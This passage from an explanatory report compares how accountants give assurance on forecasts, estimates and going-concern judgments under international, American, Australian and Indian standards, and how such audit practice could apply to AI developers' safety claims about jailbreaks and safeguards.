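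Auditors check the forecast's disclosures. The forecast must be dated, and management must confirm that the assumptions were appropriate on that date, even if it gathered the underlying information earlier. If an important assumption is very uncertain, the company must disclose the uncertainty and how sensitive the results are to it. If the company gives a range, it must explain how it chose the ends and must not choose them to mislead readers.

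ICAEW's *Guidance for Preparers of Prospective Financial Information* (2020), from the institute of chartered accountants for England and Wales, describes in more detail what a company should tell readers about an uncertainty. Its example is a company whose revenue next year depends on a regulator approving a new product:

- The uncertainty is whether the regulator will approve it.
- The assumption is that approval will come by the end of the current financial year.
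- The determining factors include meeting technical requirements, passing tests and obtaining expert support.
- The alternative outcome is that the company sells none of the new product.

An AI developer could use the same four headings for an assumption such as "attackers will not find a jailbreak that works on most harmful requests". For the alternative outcome, the developer would describe what the model could help attackers do if they found one. Developers may be least keen to write this part down.

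More disclosure doesn't always help. ICAEW warns that several large uncertainties can interact until readers can no longer follow the explanation and the forecast is no longer useful. A company can make its claim less precise, for example by giving a range or a minimum, but this can mislead readers. If the bicycle maker promised a profit of "at least $50,000" while expecting $600,000, the statement might be true and still give readers the wrong idea.

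### The auditor's report

In a report under ISAE 3400, the auditor identifies the forecast, states that management is responsible for it and its assumptions, and gives two conclusions and a warning.

The first conclusion is worded negatively, like a limited assurance conclusion. The auditor states that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the assumptions do not provide a reasonable basis for the forecast. The standard leaves some room for a positive opinion on the assumptions, and accountants in different countries have treated this option differently. The second conclusion is a positive opinion that the forecast is "properly prepared on the basis of the assumptions" and that its presentation follows the relevant financial reporting framework. The auditor also warns that actual results are likely to differ from the forecast, perhaps materially, because "anticipated events frequently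 do not occur as expected".

The two conclusions differ in form because the evidence differs. Everything needed to check the bicycle maker's multiplication exists when the auditor signs, but evidence that customers will pay $500 next year is much weaker, however hard the auditor looks.

A report on a projection also has to state the projection's purpose and caution readers against using it for anything else. Its conclusion on the assumptions includes the words "assuming that", followed by the hypothetical assumptions. For the bicycle maker, the hypothetical assumption is that the retail chain will stock its bicycles. The report also gives a stronger warning that even if the chain stocks the bicycles, the results are still likely to differ from the projection, because other expected events may not happen.

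The auditor's options depend on what is wrong. If the disclosure is inadequate, the auditor can give a qualified opinion (acceptable except for a stated problem), give an adverse one (not acceptable), or withdraw. If a significant assumption doesn't provide a reasonable basis, the auditor must give an adverse opinion or withdraw, presumably because one bad assumption can make every figure that depends on it unreliable. If circumstances prevented the auditor from doing necessary work, the auditor must withdraw or disclaim an opinion (decline to give one and explain why).

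### Why the auditor does not predict the result

Under ISAE 3400, auditors are "not in a position" to give an opinion on whether the forecast will come true, because the events have not happened and may never happen. The evidence for the assumptions is also mostly about the future, and therefore speculative. An order book can show that customers have ordered 9,000 bicycles, but some of them may cancel.

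Accountants in India could face discipline for letting their names appear with an earnings forecast in a way that suggests they vouch for its accuracy. The Institute of Chartered Accountants of India (ICAI) cites a law that makes this professional misconduct. Accountants may still review forecasts if they make the sources and main assumptions clear.

The auditor won't say whether the company will make $600,000, but the auditor's report can still give readers confidence in the forecast. ICAEW distinguishes this confidence from believing that the forecast will come true. Readers can be confident that a good forecast reflects what the company knew, or ought to have known, when it prepared it, and that it contains no material errors or omissions. An auditor's examination can support that confidence by catching an invented order, an arithmetical mistake or a plant that is too small, but it offers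 little protection against a recession that nobody saw coming.

### Applying the steps to AI safety claims

Most of the auditor's steps have a recognisable equivalent in AI safety, though some depend on things developers don't yet produce. The numbers in the table refer to paragraphs of ISAE 3400.

| Step for a financial forecast | Equivalent for an AI safety claim | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
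| Refuse unrealistic assumptions or unsuitable uses (11) | Refuse a claim that assumes nobody will try to jailbreak the model | Yes |
| Study past forecast errors (13) | Compare earlier predictions about models and safeguards with events | Yes, if the developer recorded its predictions |
| Compare with past results (14) | Compare with earlier models | Often fails for a new model |
| Limit the period (16) | Set a date or event, such as a major upgrade, after which the claim lapses | Yes, but the period may be short |
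| Find evidence for best estimates (18) | Examine the tests and incident data behind assumptions about attackers | Partly |
| Follow hypothetical assumptions through (19, 20) | Check that monitoring would cope if usage doubled | Yes |
| Recalculate and check consistency (21) | Recount scores and check that all tests used the same model version | Fails where words replace a calculation |
| Focus on sensitive assumptions (22) | Vary the attackers' skill or the testers' effort at elicitation | Partly |
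| Check disclosure (26) | Check that the developer dated and labelled its assumptions | Yes, within the limits of secrecy |
| Give an opinion on presentation (27) | Compare the claim's presentation with an agreed framework | Fails until such a framework exists |

The plant-capacity check applies especially well to AI safety frameworks. Suppose a developer's staff can review 2,000 suspicious accounts a day and its filters flag 1,500. The developer claims that its safeguards would still work if usage doubled. The filters would flag about 3,000 accounts a day, and the staff would be unable to review about 1,000 of them. An auditor could find this problem without knowing whether usage will double, and without special knowledge of how the model works.

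### Claims in words

ISAE 3400 does not apply to prospective information "expressed in general or narrative terms", such as management's discussion of its prospects in an annual report, although many of the standard's procedures may suit such material. Most safety claims are narrative. For example, OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk contains no figure. Even a numerical safety claim would fall outside ISAE 3400 because it is not financial. An auditor would have to examine safety claims under ISAE 3000 and borrow procedures from ISAE 3400.

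The more serious problem with a narrative claim is that the auditor can't recalculate it. The bicycle maker's $600,000 profit is calculated from its assumptions, so anyone who accepts them must also accept the profit. But no formula connects a developer's assumptions about attackers to the conclusion that its safeguards are sufficient.

To forecast severe harm, a developer might assume that people make 5,000 serious attempts a year to get help with an attack, that safeguards stop 99% of them, and that each of the 50 successful attempts has a 1-in-500 chance of leading to severe harm. That gives 0.1 expected cases a year, or about one every ten years. An auditor could check the arithmetic and would quickly see that the expected number of cases doubles if the safeguards stop 98% of attempts instead of 99%. Readers may mistake the result for a measurement when its inputs are partly guesses,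 so the developer would do better to publish a range and explain how it chose the upper and lower limits.

Unlike ISAE 3400, ICAEW's guidance for companies covers qualitative statements about a company's financial future as well as figures. But it excludes clearly aspirational statements, such as goals and targets, because reasonable readers won't put much confidence in them. By that test, Google DeepMind's statement that its framework "aims to address severe risks" is aspirational.

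### The missing presentation framework

The auditor's positive opinion on a forecast has two parts, and the second is about whether the forecast's presentation follows a financial reporting framework. Such a framework gives "profit" the same meaning in the forecast and in the company's accounts, but AI developers have no common equivalent.

Individual companies have begun to write their own rules on presentation. Anthropic's policy has sections on redactions and on what a Risk Report and an external review should contain. OpenAI's framework describes how the company will confirm internally, and show outsiders, that its safeguards are sufficient. An auditor could report that a claim followed the developer's own rules. Readers still couldn't compare it with a rival's claim, and the developer could change the rules, as OpenAI was preparing to do in August 2026.

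The accounting profession may not supply a common framework either. The IAASB plans to research other specialised assurance work, which could lead to new standards. But it will consider how close such work is to general-purpose company reporting when deciding whether the work falls within its remit, and AI safety claims are very different from company accounts.

### A new model has little history

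Auditors compare a company's assumptions with its past results. If the bicycle maker has never sold more than 8,500 bicycles in a year, a forecast of 9,000 needs some explanation and one of 20,000 needs much more. A newly trained AI model has no past results. The records of earlier models help with some questions, such as how quickly staff respond to alerts, but may be little help with questions about new abilities. When OpenAI released Astra, for example, it had no experience of how attackers behave when a model that capable is available.

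Accountants have a similar problem with start-ups, which have little history to check. The only guidance in ISAE 3400 for this case is to consider the surrounding facts and how they affect the examination. Dainelli and Mengoni would skip the historical check for start-ups and rely entirely on information about the future. They also regard history as a poor guide in fast-changing industries. An auditor of a new model may have to skip the historical check too, but should then tell readers that one of the usual checks was not possible.

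A track record for claims about severe harm is also hard to build up afterwards. ICAEW advises companies to prepare forecasts that readers can later compare with results, partly because people forecast more carefully when they expect to answer for the outcome. The bicycle maker's $600,000 forecast can be compared with its actual profit within a year or so, but a claim that severe harm is very unlikely may never be tested this way. A year without severe harm is 99.9% likely if the true annual chance is 1 in 1,000, and still 90% likely if it is 1 in 10, so one such year gives an auditor almost no evidence about which figure is right.

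Developers could partly address this by adding smaller predictions to the large one, such as how many working jailbreaks outsiders will report in the next six months, how long staff will take to fix them, or what share of harmful requests will get past the filters in a repeat test. These predictions would be wrong often enough to give the auditor a useful record of forecast errors by the second or third audit.

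## Whether assumptions can receive more than limited assurance

Accountants agree that an auditor can't vouch for a forecast's result, but their rules differ on the assumptions behind it. Under the international standard, ISAE 3400, an auditor ordinarily reports only that nothing has come up to suggest that the assumptions are an unreasonable basis for the forecast. Under American rules, the auditor states that they are a reasonable basis. A claim such as "the safeguards are sufficient" depends heavily on assumptions about attackers and users. If the international standard is right, even an auditor with complete access to a developer's records could give only limited assurance on a large part of that claim.

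### The international standard and its national versions

Under paragraph 9 of ISAE 3400, an auditor by default gives only "moderate" assurance (an older term for limited assurance) on assumptions, because the available evidence may make a positive opinion difficult to support. But an auditor who reaches an appropriate level of satisfaction may give positive assurance.

The exception is awkward to use because ISAE 3400 contains no test for when an auditor is satisfied enough, which leaves the decision to judgment. The IAASB's list of what a report should contain also includes a statement of negative assurance on the assumptions, with no alternative wording for an auditor who can give more assurance.

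India's version of the international standard, from ICAI, has the same default and almost the same explanation for it, but no exception. It also omits the statement that auditors need not obtain evidence for hypothetical assumptions. Indian law forbids accountants to vouch for a forecast's accuracy, which might explain the extra caution. But an auditor who calls an assumption reasonable isn't vouching for the forecast's accuracy, so the law alone wouldn't require leaving out the exception.

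Australia used to have the exception but later dropped it. Under the Australian Accounting Research Foundation's *The Audit of Prospective Financial Information* (2002), auditors ordinarily gave negative assurance on best-estimate assumptions but could give a positive opinion if they had enough evidence. They could not give any opinion on hypothetical assumptions. Auditors gave negative assurance because the evidence was weak, but they still had to do the work of an audit rather than the lesser work of a review, which is the usual name for a limited assurance engagement.

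Australia's current rule comes from the national Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB). The AUASB's *Assurance Engagements involving Corporate Fundraisings and/or Prospective Financial Information* (2022) divides a forecast into three elements and sets the available level of assurance for each:

- the assumptions: limited assurance only
- whether the company prepared the forecast properly from those assumptions and its stated accounting basis: limited or reasonable assurance
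- whether the forecast as a whole is reasonable: limited assurance only.

The AUASB's 2012 edition, which took effect in July 2013, had the same limits. These limits are consistent with each other, because a forecast can't deserve more confidence than the assumptions it depends on.

In Australia, limited assurance on assumptions still requires plenty of work. The auditor follows procedures much like those in ISAE 3400 and must also ask management how likely each assumption is to come about. An AI developer that received limited assurance under such rules would have faced serious questions about its assumptions.

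### Verification and validation under ISO standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has had a similar debate about greenhouse gases. Its standards separate verification, which covers data about the past, from validation, which covers statements about the future. A verifier might check how much carbon dioxide a factory emitted last year. A validator might examine a forecast of how much a new forest will absorb over the next 20 years and evaluate whether its assumptions, limitations and methods are reasonable.

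This split left unclear whether a validation could give any assurance, because ISO's definitions of reasonable and limited assurance refer only to historical information. In August 2022, the International Accreditation Forum, an association of the bodies that accredit validators and verifiers, put the question to ISO. Three people, from Canada, the United States and Australia, drafted a reply for a committee meeting that October.

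ISO's *Proposed response to IAF request for clarification of intent* (2022) says that a validation gives assurance, but "only at the limited level". This assurance covers the assumptions, limitations and methods, but not the forecast itself. The response acknowledges that the relevant clause of ISO 14064-3 does not restrict validators to limited assurance. It relies on the standard's sample opinions, which use negative wording, and on similar wording in ISAE 3400.

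These are weak grounds for a ban. A sample opinion illustrates acceptable wording without ruling out other wording. The drafters quoted the negative statement that ISAE 3400 requires in a report, but not the exception in paragraph 9. They also reasoned that a negatively worded opinion gives only limited assurance, but the level of assurance also depends on the evidence and work behind the opinion. The document is a proposal for discussion, so a validator who wants to rely on it should confirm what the committee decided and what the edition now in force requires.

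The drafters also pointed validators to guidance that seems to ask for more than reasonable assumptions. Under that guidance, validation applies when a validator can obtain sufficient evidence that the future emissions or removals "are likely to occur". A forest owner's assumptions could be reasonable even if the project was unlikely to succeed, for example if success depended on a rare run of good weather and the owner had disclosed this. A validator would need to know whether to check that the assumptions are reasonable or that the project is likely to succeed.

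The distinction between verification and validation is useful for AI safety claims. An auditor could verify a refusal rate and validate the assumption that future attackers will resemble the people who tested the model. The terms could cause confusion, though, because "validation" in machine learning usually means measuring a model's performance on data held back from training. The result records something that has already happened, so ISO would treat checking it as verification.

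### The American rule

In the United States, an accountant who examines a forecast gives a positive opinion on its assumptions. The standard report in the PCAOB's AT Section 301, *Financial Forecasts and Projections*, contains the opinion that "the underlying assumptions provide a reasonable basis for management's forecast", followed by a warning that actual results will usually differ.

The accountant can give this opinion if management confirms that the forecast reflects its best knowledge of what to expect, and if the examination supports two conclusions. The first is that management has explicitly identified every factor it expects to affect the results materially and has made an appropriate assumption about each. The second is that the assumptions have suitable support, meaning that the "preponderance of information" supports each significant one. In American law, the similar phrase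 "preponderance of the evidence" means that a claim is more likely true than not, but AT 301 doesn't give a numerical threshold for its own phrase.

To judge the support, the accountant makes checks similar to those in ISAE 3400, and also considers whether the underlying data are comparable across periods and whether management's reasoning from the data makes sense. An AI auditor could ask the same questions about an assumption that attackers will rarely succeed. For example, the auditor could check whether the developer combined results from testers who had two days with results from testers who had two months, without allowing for the difference.

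American accountants can offer less than an examination, but they cannot offer limited assurance. In a compilation, they help assemble the forecast, read it for obvious problems and give no assurance. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, they carry out specified steps and report what they found. *AT-C 305 Prospective Financial Information*, a guide to the current standard of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), lists only examinations and agreed-upon procedures. The AICPA's handbook on forecasts also covers preparation and compilation, but it does not list a review. An Australian auditor can therefore give at most limited assurance on assumptions, while an American auditor gives either a full opinion or no assurance.

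The PCAOB also restricts who may receive a "what if" projection. Only an ordinary forecast is suitable for general use, because the public can't question a company about its assumptions. Unless it supplements a forecast, a projection is meant for people who negotiate directly with the company, such as a bank considering a loan. By analogy, a developer could show a regulator an audited claim that its model is safe "assuming that nobody steals the weights" (the learned numbers that make the model work). It shouldn't publish the same claim with an auditor's name attached unless it also publishes what it expects to happen.

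| Rule | Opinion on the assumptions | Opinion on preparation |
|---|---|---|
| International (ISAE 3400) | Negative by default, positive if the auditor is satisfied enough | Positive |
| India | Negative | Positive |
| Australia, 2002 | Ordinarily negative, positive with enough evidence | Positive |
| Australia, since 2013 | Limited assurance only | Limited or reasonable assurance |
| ISO proposal, 2022 | Limited assurance only | Positive in the sample wording |
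| United States | Positive | Positive |

### When an assumption fails or nobody can evaluate it

Under AT 301, an accountant who finds a significant assumption unreasonable must give an adverse opinion on the forecast. The PCAOB's example is a company that assumes its sales to the US defence department will continue at their current level, even though its contracts are about to expire, nobody is negotiating new ones, and the government has already hired another company to supply the same items.

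The accountant is not allowed to write that the assumptions are reasonable "except for" the defence contracts. According to the PCAOB, readers would find such an opinion difficult to interpret because the parts of a forecast are sensitive and interrelated. A reader who learns that stock in a company's past accounts is overstated by $200,000 can roughly correct for the error, but correcting a forecast is harder.

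Suppose the bicycle maker from the previous section assumes a price of $500, and the auditor thinks customers will pay at most $440. At 9,000 sales, the lower price would cut the profit from $600,000 to $60,000. But cheaper bicycles might sell better, and at 10,000 sales the profit would be $200,000. A reader told that the forecast was reasonable "except for the price" wouldn't know which figure to use, or whether the company would build that many bicycles.

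The auditor can still give an "except for" opinion when the company leaves out its accounting policies or another required disclosure that isn't a significant assumption. If the company doesn't disclose a significant assumption, the auditor must give an adverse opinion.

The accountant gives no opinion if they can't evaluate a significant assumption. In the PCAOB's example, 23% of a company's forecast net income is its share of the profits of another business, which hasn't made a forecast. The accountant can't find suitable support for that share, so they disclaim an opinion on the entire forecast and explain why, even though nothing suggests that the assumption is wrong.

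An auditor of AI safety claims would face both situations. A developer might assume that attackers rarely share working jailbreaks when its own incident records show that they often do, which would call for an adverse opinion. If it assumed that staff at a cloud provider can't copy its model, but the provider refused to let the auditor see its security controls, the auditor would have to issue a disclaimer. A developer could limit the effect of a bad assumption by making separate claims about, for example, cyberattacks and biological weapons, because the assumption might affect the opinion on only one of them.

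Australia's 2002 standard was more flexible than AT 301 about missing evidence. An auditor who couldn't carry out a necessary procedure could issue an "except for" opinion or decline to form one. But it was stricter about withdrawal than the international standard, which lets auditors withdraw if an assumption turns out to be unreasonable. The Australian drafters removed this option because they believed that an auditor who had accepted the work had a responsibility to report, and that the auditor's duty is "to convey information, not merely arouse enquiry". Their approach seems better for AI safety, where the public might never learn why an auditor withdrew.

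Under Australia's current standard, auditors treat an assumption as hypothetical if it lacks supporting evidence and they decide that it doesn't have reasonable grounds. The country's securities regulator considers forecasts likely to mislead if they rest on material hypothetical assumptions, and does not permit them in public documents such as prospectuses. Unlike American accountants, Australian auditors can also give a qualified conclusion if a problem is material but not pervasive.

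### The argument for the limit

The case for allowing only limited assurance on assumptions has three premises:

1. Evidence for assumptions is about events that haven't happened, so it is speculative.
2. Reasonable assurance requires enough evidence to make it unlikely that the auditor has passed a materially misstated claim.
3. Speculative evidence can't make that error unlikely enough.

If all three premises are true, an auditor can't give reasonable assurance on assumptions. The premise about speculative evidence appears in ISAE 3400 and its Indian and Australian counterparts. The premise about error follows from the definitions of the two levels of assurance, for example in the glossary of the *2009 Auditing Handbook*. The standards offer less support for the claim that speculative evidence is never good enough. Both ISAE 3400 and its Indian version state that a positive opinion "may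 be difficult" to support, which justifies limited assurance as the default but not a ban on reasonable assurance.

Evidence about the future also varies a lot in quality. The bicycle maker might support its sales forecast with signed orders and deposits, or with a survey in which people said they liked the bicycle. Both are speculative because customers may still change their minds, but the orders are much stronger evidence. Likewise, an AI developer may have six months of records to support an assumption that its staff can review 2,000 suspicious accounts a day. It would have much less evidence to support an assumption that nobody will invent a new kind of jailbreak. Under a strict limit, an auditor would have to give both assumptions the same level of assurance.

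Companies pay their auditors and would usually prefer a positive opinion, so auditors who are free to give one may face pressure to do so too often. A strict limit protects them from that pressure, and readers don't have to wonder how an auditor used the freedom. But this argument about incentives doesn't show that the evidence is always too weak.

### Reasonable today or true tomorrow

The main objection to the limit is that the auditor judges only whether an assumption is reasonable on the date of the forecast, given what the company knows or should know at that time. An auditor who calls a well-supported sales assumption reasonable is still right even if an unexpected recession later halves the company's sales.

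The argument for the limit is ambiguous, because calling an assumption "misstated" could mean that it will turn out to be false or that the company has no reasonable basis for it now. The auditor does have only speculative evidence about whether the assumption will turn out to be false, but no standard requires an opinion on that. Much of the evidence about whether the company has a reasonable basis already exists. The auditor can read the orders, test results and internal objections, and check whether the company ignored anything important.

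The objection is strong, but present facts, such as a model's hidden abilities, can still be hard to establish, and testers may miss them. To decide whether evidence supports an assumption, an auditor has to judge how reliable a guide it is. Bicycle makers have long experience of how orders turn into sales, but AI developers have much less experience of how attacks by hired testers compare with attacks by strangers after a release. Two competent auditors could read the same test results and disagree about how far they support the developer's assumption.

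This disagreement is a reason to stop at limited assurance only if it comes from weak evidence. If it comes from a vague standard of what is "reasonable", auditors can't give limited assurance either, because ISAE 3000 requires suitable criteria at both levels. The evidence must also be enough to support limited assurance but not reasonable assurance. That will be true of only some assumptions, and auditors already give reasonable assurance on company accounts that contain estimates about the future.

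The exception in ISAE 3400 therefore seems better than a ban. An auditor should be able to give reasonable assurance that an assumption is reasonable if the field has an accepted way to judge the supporting evidence and a record of how well such judgments have turned out. Assumptions about staffing or computing capacity might qualify now, but assumptions about how attackers will respond to a much more capable model probably don't. An auditor may still be able to give limited assurance on assumptions about attackers if the developer has stated them clearly and the auditor can obtain enough evidence for a meaningful conclusion.

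### Level of assurance and strength of claim

The level of assurance concerns how likely the auditor is to have wrongly passed a claim. It is separate from the strength of the claim, which depends on how much must be true for the claim to hold. An auditor can be very sure of a claim that hardly reassures anyone. For example, an auditor might have excellent evidence that the annual chance of severe harm from a model is below 1 in 2, but poor evidence that it is below 1 in 10,000. Most readers would find limited assurance on the stronger claim more useful than reasonable assurance on the weaker one.

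Suppose a developer assumes that, in the next six months, nobody outside the company will find a jailbreak that works on most harmful requests. It could ask an auditor to report on any of these claims:

| Claim | What would make it false | Assurance an auditor might give |
|---|---|---|
| The developer reviewed its test results and past incidents before making the assumption | It skipped the review | Reasonable |
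| The information available on that date supported the assumption | The balance of the information pointed the other way | Limited, or reasonable if the evidence were unusually good |
| Nobody will find such a jailbreak in the six months | Someone finds one | None |

American and Australian accountants would both refuse to give assurance that nobody will find the jailbreak, but both would probably be willing to report on the developer's review. They would disagree mainly about how to report on whether the available information supported the assumption.

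Australia and the United States expect companies to have much the same support for their forecasts. In Australia, a company has reasonable grounds for a statement only if it has a "sufficient objective foundation" for it. In the United States, an older edition of the AICPA's *Guide for Prospective Financial Information* uses a "reasonably objective basis" as a test of whether to present a forecast at all. Yet Australian auditors may give only limited assurance on the assumptions, while American auditors give a positive opinion.

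The American opinion is also weaker than it might sound, because a preponderance of information can leave considerable doubt. Suppose a safety claim depends on five independent assumptions, each 60% likely to hold. If a preponderance means "more likely than not", all five meet that standard, but the chance that they all hold is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Even if each were 90% likely, the chance would be only 59%. To be 95% confident that all five will hold, the developer would need to be about 99% confident in each.

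This is less of a problem for a profit forecast, because errors can cancel out. If the bicycle maker sells fewer bicycles than expected but pays less for parts, its profit may still be close to $600,000. But a safety claim may fail completely if one assumption is wrong. For example, a developer might rely on filters to catch harmful requests, staff to review what the filters catch, and account bans to stop the people responsible. If the filters don't work, the staff have nothing to review and the developer doesn't know whom to ban.

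Safeguards can also back each other up. If either of two independent safeguards is enough to stop an attack, and each is 60% likely to work, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.4², or 84%. The benefit shrinks if the same trick defeats both. An auditor therefore has to understand how the developer's claim depends on the assumptions together, rather than judge each one separately and add up the results. The criteria should also state how much support each assumption needs, since "more likely than not" may be adequate for a backup safeguard but far too weak for one without a backup.

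A positive opinion on a modest claim may look better in public than a negative one on an important claim, so a developer has an incentive to weaken its claims, for example by making them about its process instead of the outcome. Readers should therefore check what the auditor examined before they consider the level of assurance.

### Studies of audited forecasts

Canada provides some evidence on whether a higher level of assurance improves forecasts. Auditors there used to review the earnings forecasts that companies included in share prospectuses, but a 1989 regulation required them to audit the forecasts instead. McConomy (1998), in *Bias and Accuracy of Management Earnings Forecasts*, compared forecasts by companies selling shares to the public for the first time under the two systems. The audited forecasts were significantly less biased towards optimism than the reviewed ones. They were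 also more accurate, but this difference was only marginally significant.

Bias and accuracy can change separately. Suppose three companies forecast profits 20% too high and a fourth forecasts a profit 20% too low. The forecasts are 10% too high on average, and the typical error is 20%. If auditing turned one overestimate into an equally large underestimate, the average bias would fall to zero but the typical error would still be 20%. Auditors can challenge a manager who chooses convenient assumptions, but they can't supply information about the future that nobody has. An audit of AI safety claims might similarly do more to reduce wishful thinking than to improve predictions of what attackers will do.

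McConomy's comparison can't fully separate the effect of auditing from other changes in Canada at the time. For example, if some companies stopped publishing forecasts when audits became compulsory, the remaining forecasts might have been more cautious even if the auditors changed nothing.

In *Auditor Quality and the Accuracy of Management Earnings Forecasts*, Clarkson (2000) studied whether the choice of auditor mattered for the accuracy of forecasts from companies joining the Toronto Stock Exchange. In the period when auditors only reviewed forecasts, those from clients of the six largest accounting firms were not significantly more accurate than others, after controlling for business risk. In the period when auditors had to audit forecasts, clients of the six largest firms made smaller errors, and the change between the two periods was statistically significant.

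One explanation is that an auditor's skill matters more when the work is more demanding. This would fit with McConomy's small average improvement if mainly the clients of large firms benefited. But companies choose their auditors, and those that chose large firms may have had more predictable businesses in ways that Clarkson's measures of risk didn't capture. For AI safety, the finding suggests that requiring a higher level of assurance may achieve little if auditors lack the skills to provide it.

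The level of assurance also affects what readers believe. *Assurance provided by auditors' reports on prospective financial information* (Schelluch and Gay, 2006) compared the beliefs of auditors, users and preparers of forecasts. Participants recognised that a positive opinion offered more assurance than a negative one. However, the shareholders' answers suggested that negative assurance on assumptions in an audit report might confuse readers and might not give the market what it wants. Australia's 2002 standard ordinarily produced this combination, since the conclusion on assumptions was based on audit work but worded like the conclusion of a review.

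The auditors in the study also considered forecasts more reliable than the users or preparers did. An auditor who has spent weeks checking a developer's assumptions might come to trust them too much, so it would make sense for someone outside the audit team to challenge the conclusion before the auditor signs.

More pressure from auditors doesn't always produce better forecasts. *Audit quality and attributes of management earnings forecasts* found that voluntary forecasts by clients of the five largest audit firms had larger errors, a downward bias and less precision. These firms had audited the companies' accounts, not the forecasts, so the study doesn't directly contradict the Canadian results. But it shows how managers might respond to a strict auditor, by setting targets that are easy to beat and describing them vaguely. An AI developer could do the same by predicting more successful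 attacks than it expects.

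## Audits of estimates, going concern and sustainability targets

Auditors give reasonable assurance on company accounts every year, although many figures in them depend on the future. A bank's accounts include an estimate of the loans its customers will fail to repay, and nearly every company's accounts assume that the company will stay in business. Auditors also report on sustainability targets that may be years or decades away. They don't predict the outcome in any of these cases, but they can often give a stronger conclusion than the negative one they ordinarily give on a forecast's assumptions. Their reasons for doing so help to show which AI safety claims might also deserve a stronger conclusion.

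### Expected loan losses

A bank must estimate how much of its lending won't be repaid. Newer accounting rules, which the IAASB describes in its *Basis for Conclusions* on auditing estimates, base this figure on expected losses, so it includes defaults that haven't happened yet. An auditor examines the figure under the IAASB's *ISA 540 (Revised)*, the international standard on auditing accounting estimates. It also covers estimates such as the cost of future warranty repairs and the likely result of a lawsuit.

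The auditor has to decide whether the estimate is reasonable. Under ISA 540, an estimate is reasonable if the bank applied its accounting rules appropriately in choosing a method, assumptions and data, settling on one figure, and telling readers how uncertain that figure is. As with a forecast's assumptions, an estimate can be reasonable even if actual losses turn out to be much higher.

The auditor must use at least one of three approaches:

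- Look at what has happened since the end of the year. If a company settles a lawsuit in February, the settlement is good evidence about the estimate in its December accounts.
- Test how management made the estimate.
- Make an independent estimate, as a single figure or a range.

An auditor of loan losses can learn little about a five-year loan from later events, so they would rely mainly on the other two approaches. To test the bank's method, the auditor checks that it suits the accounting rules and that the calculations are correct. The auditor also examines any adjustments to the results, such as an amount the bank might add because it built its model on data from years without a recession.

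The bank's assumptions must be consistent with each other and with those it uses elsewhere. If it assumes 4% unemployment when it estimates loan losses but 7% in its business plan, it needs to explain the difference. If an assumption depends on something the bank intends to do, such as selling a group of bad loans, the auditor considers whether the bank really intends to do it and is able to, and may look at how often it has carried out such plans.

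Data must be relevant and reliable, and the bank must have understood them correctly. An economic forecast from an outside source counts as data under ISA 540, while the bank's own view of how the economy will affect repayments is an assumption. An AI developer would struggle to find an outside forecast of how many jailbreaks attackers will discover next year, so most of its beliefs about attackers would count as assumptions.

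As with forecasts, the auditor must review how the bank's earlier estimates turned out. The review is not meant to question judgments that were appropriate at the time.

### An example with a range

Suppose a bank has lent $2 billion to small businesses. Management expects borrowers to default on 2% of this money, and expects to lose 40% of the defaulted amount after selling the borrowers' collateral. Its estimate is therefore $2 billion × 2% × 40%, or $16 million. (Real models are more complicated.)

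The auditor studies the bank's records, losses at similar banks and several economic forecasts, and concludes that the evidence supports default rates between 2% and 3% and losses on default between 40% and 50%.

| | Bank loses 40% of defaulted loans | Bank loses 50% of defaulted loans |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of loans default | $16 million | $20 million |
| 3% of loans default | $24 million | $30 million |

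The auditor's range is $16 million to $30 million. It may include only amounts supported by enough evidence, but the auditor doesn't need separate evidence for every figure in between if both ends are reasonable. The top of the range combines the worst default rate with the worst loss on each default. If the two couldn't occur together, the range would have to be narrower, but they easily could in a recession, when more borrowers default and their collateral sells for less.

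An estimate of $12 million would be $4 million below the lowest figure the evidence supports, and the auditor would ask the bank to correct it. The actual estimate of $16 million is within the range, but only because the bank chose the most favourable value for both assumptions. The auditor must consider whether choices that are reasonable individually suggest bias together. The auditor could check whether the bank also chose the favourable end of the range for its other estimates. The bias is fraud if management intended to mislead readers.

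An AI developer could make the same kind of choices. It might count partial answers to harmful requests as refusals, assume that most attackers have little skill, and give its testers the shortest time it could justify. An auditor who assessed each choice separately might accept all of them.

The bank's range is also wide. Suppose an error of $4 million is large enough to matter to readers of the accounts. The range is 3.5 times that amount. The IAASB accepts that ranges can be this wide, especially in banking and insurance. More audit work won't necessarily narrow the range, so what the bank tells readers about the uncertainty matters more. Reasonable assurance here means that the auditor has strong evidence that the bank followed the rules for making and explaining its estimate, not that the auditor knows the losses to within $4 million.

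Those rules also specify whether the bank's figure should be the most likely outcome or an average weighted by probability. If a bank has a 90% chance of losing $10 million and a 10% chance of losing $100 million, the most likely loss is $10 million but the weighted average is $19 million. Without a rule, the bank could defend either figure. The choice would matter even more for a claim about "the risk" from an AI model, because the most likely outcome may be no severe harm.

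An auditor of accounts also has the advantage of giving an opinion on the accounts as a whole. Loan losses are one figure among many, and some of the others, such as cash, are much easier to check. An opinion on whether a model's safeguards are sufficient would be mainly about the uncertain judgment.

The IAASB is still gathering evidence on how well its standard for auditing estimates works, through a public survey called *Post-Implementation Review of ISA 540 (Revised)* (2026). The standard has applied since December 2019. The responses may show whether auditors and companies find it useful, but opinions alone can't show whether estimates have become more accurate.

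### Going concern

Companies normally prepare their accounts on the assumption that they are going concerns, meaning that they will keep operating for the foreseeable future. This assumption affects the figures. For example, a half-built bicycle is worth something to a factory that will finish it, but very little to someone selling off the factory's assets.

The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 570 (Revised 2024), Going Concern* (2025) applies to accounts for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, so for companies that use the calendar year it will first apply to their 2027 accounts. The auditor must conclude whether management is right to prepare the accounts on a going concern basis, and whether there is a "material uncertainty", a threat likely and serious enough that the company may not survive unless management's plans work.

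The auditor first looks for threats without considering how management plans to deal with them. Examples include a loan that the company can't realistically renew or repay, the loss of a major customer, and a cyberattack that stops the business for a long time. The auditor then evaluates whether management's plans are feasible and likely to be enough, and whether management intends to carry them out and is able to. If the company's owner has promised money, the auditor also needs evidence that the owner is willing and able to pay.

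This order would suit AI audits too. An auditor could establish what harm a model without safeguards might help cause, and only then consider the safeguards. Otherwise, confidence in the safeguards might discourage people from looking closely at the model.

Management's assessment must cover at least twelve months from the date it approves the accounts. If the assessment covers less, the auditor asks management to extend it. The auditor also asks about threats that management knows of beyond that period, but doesn't have to fully assess later years.

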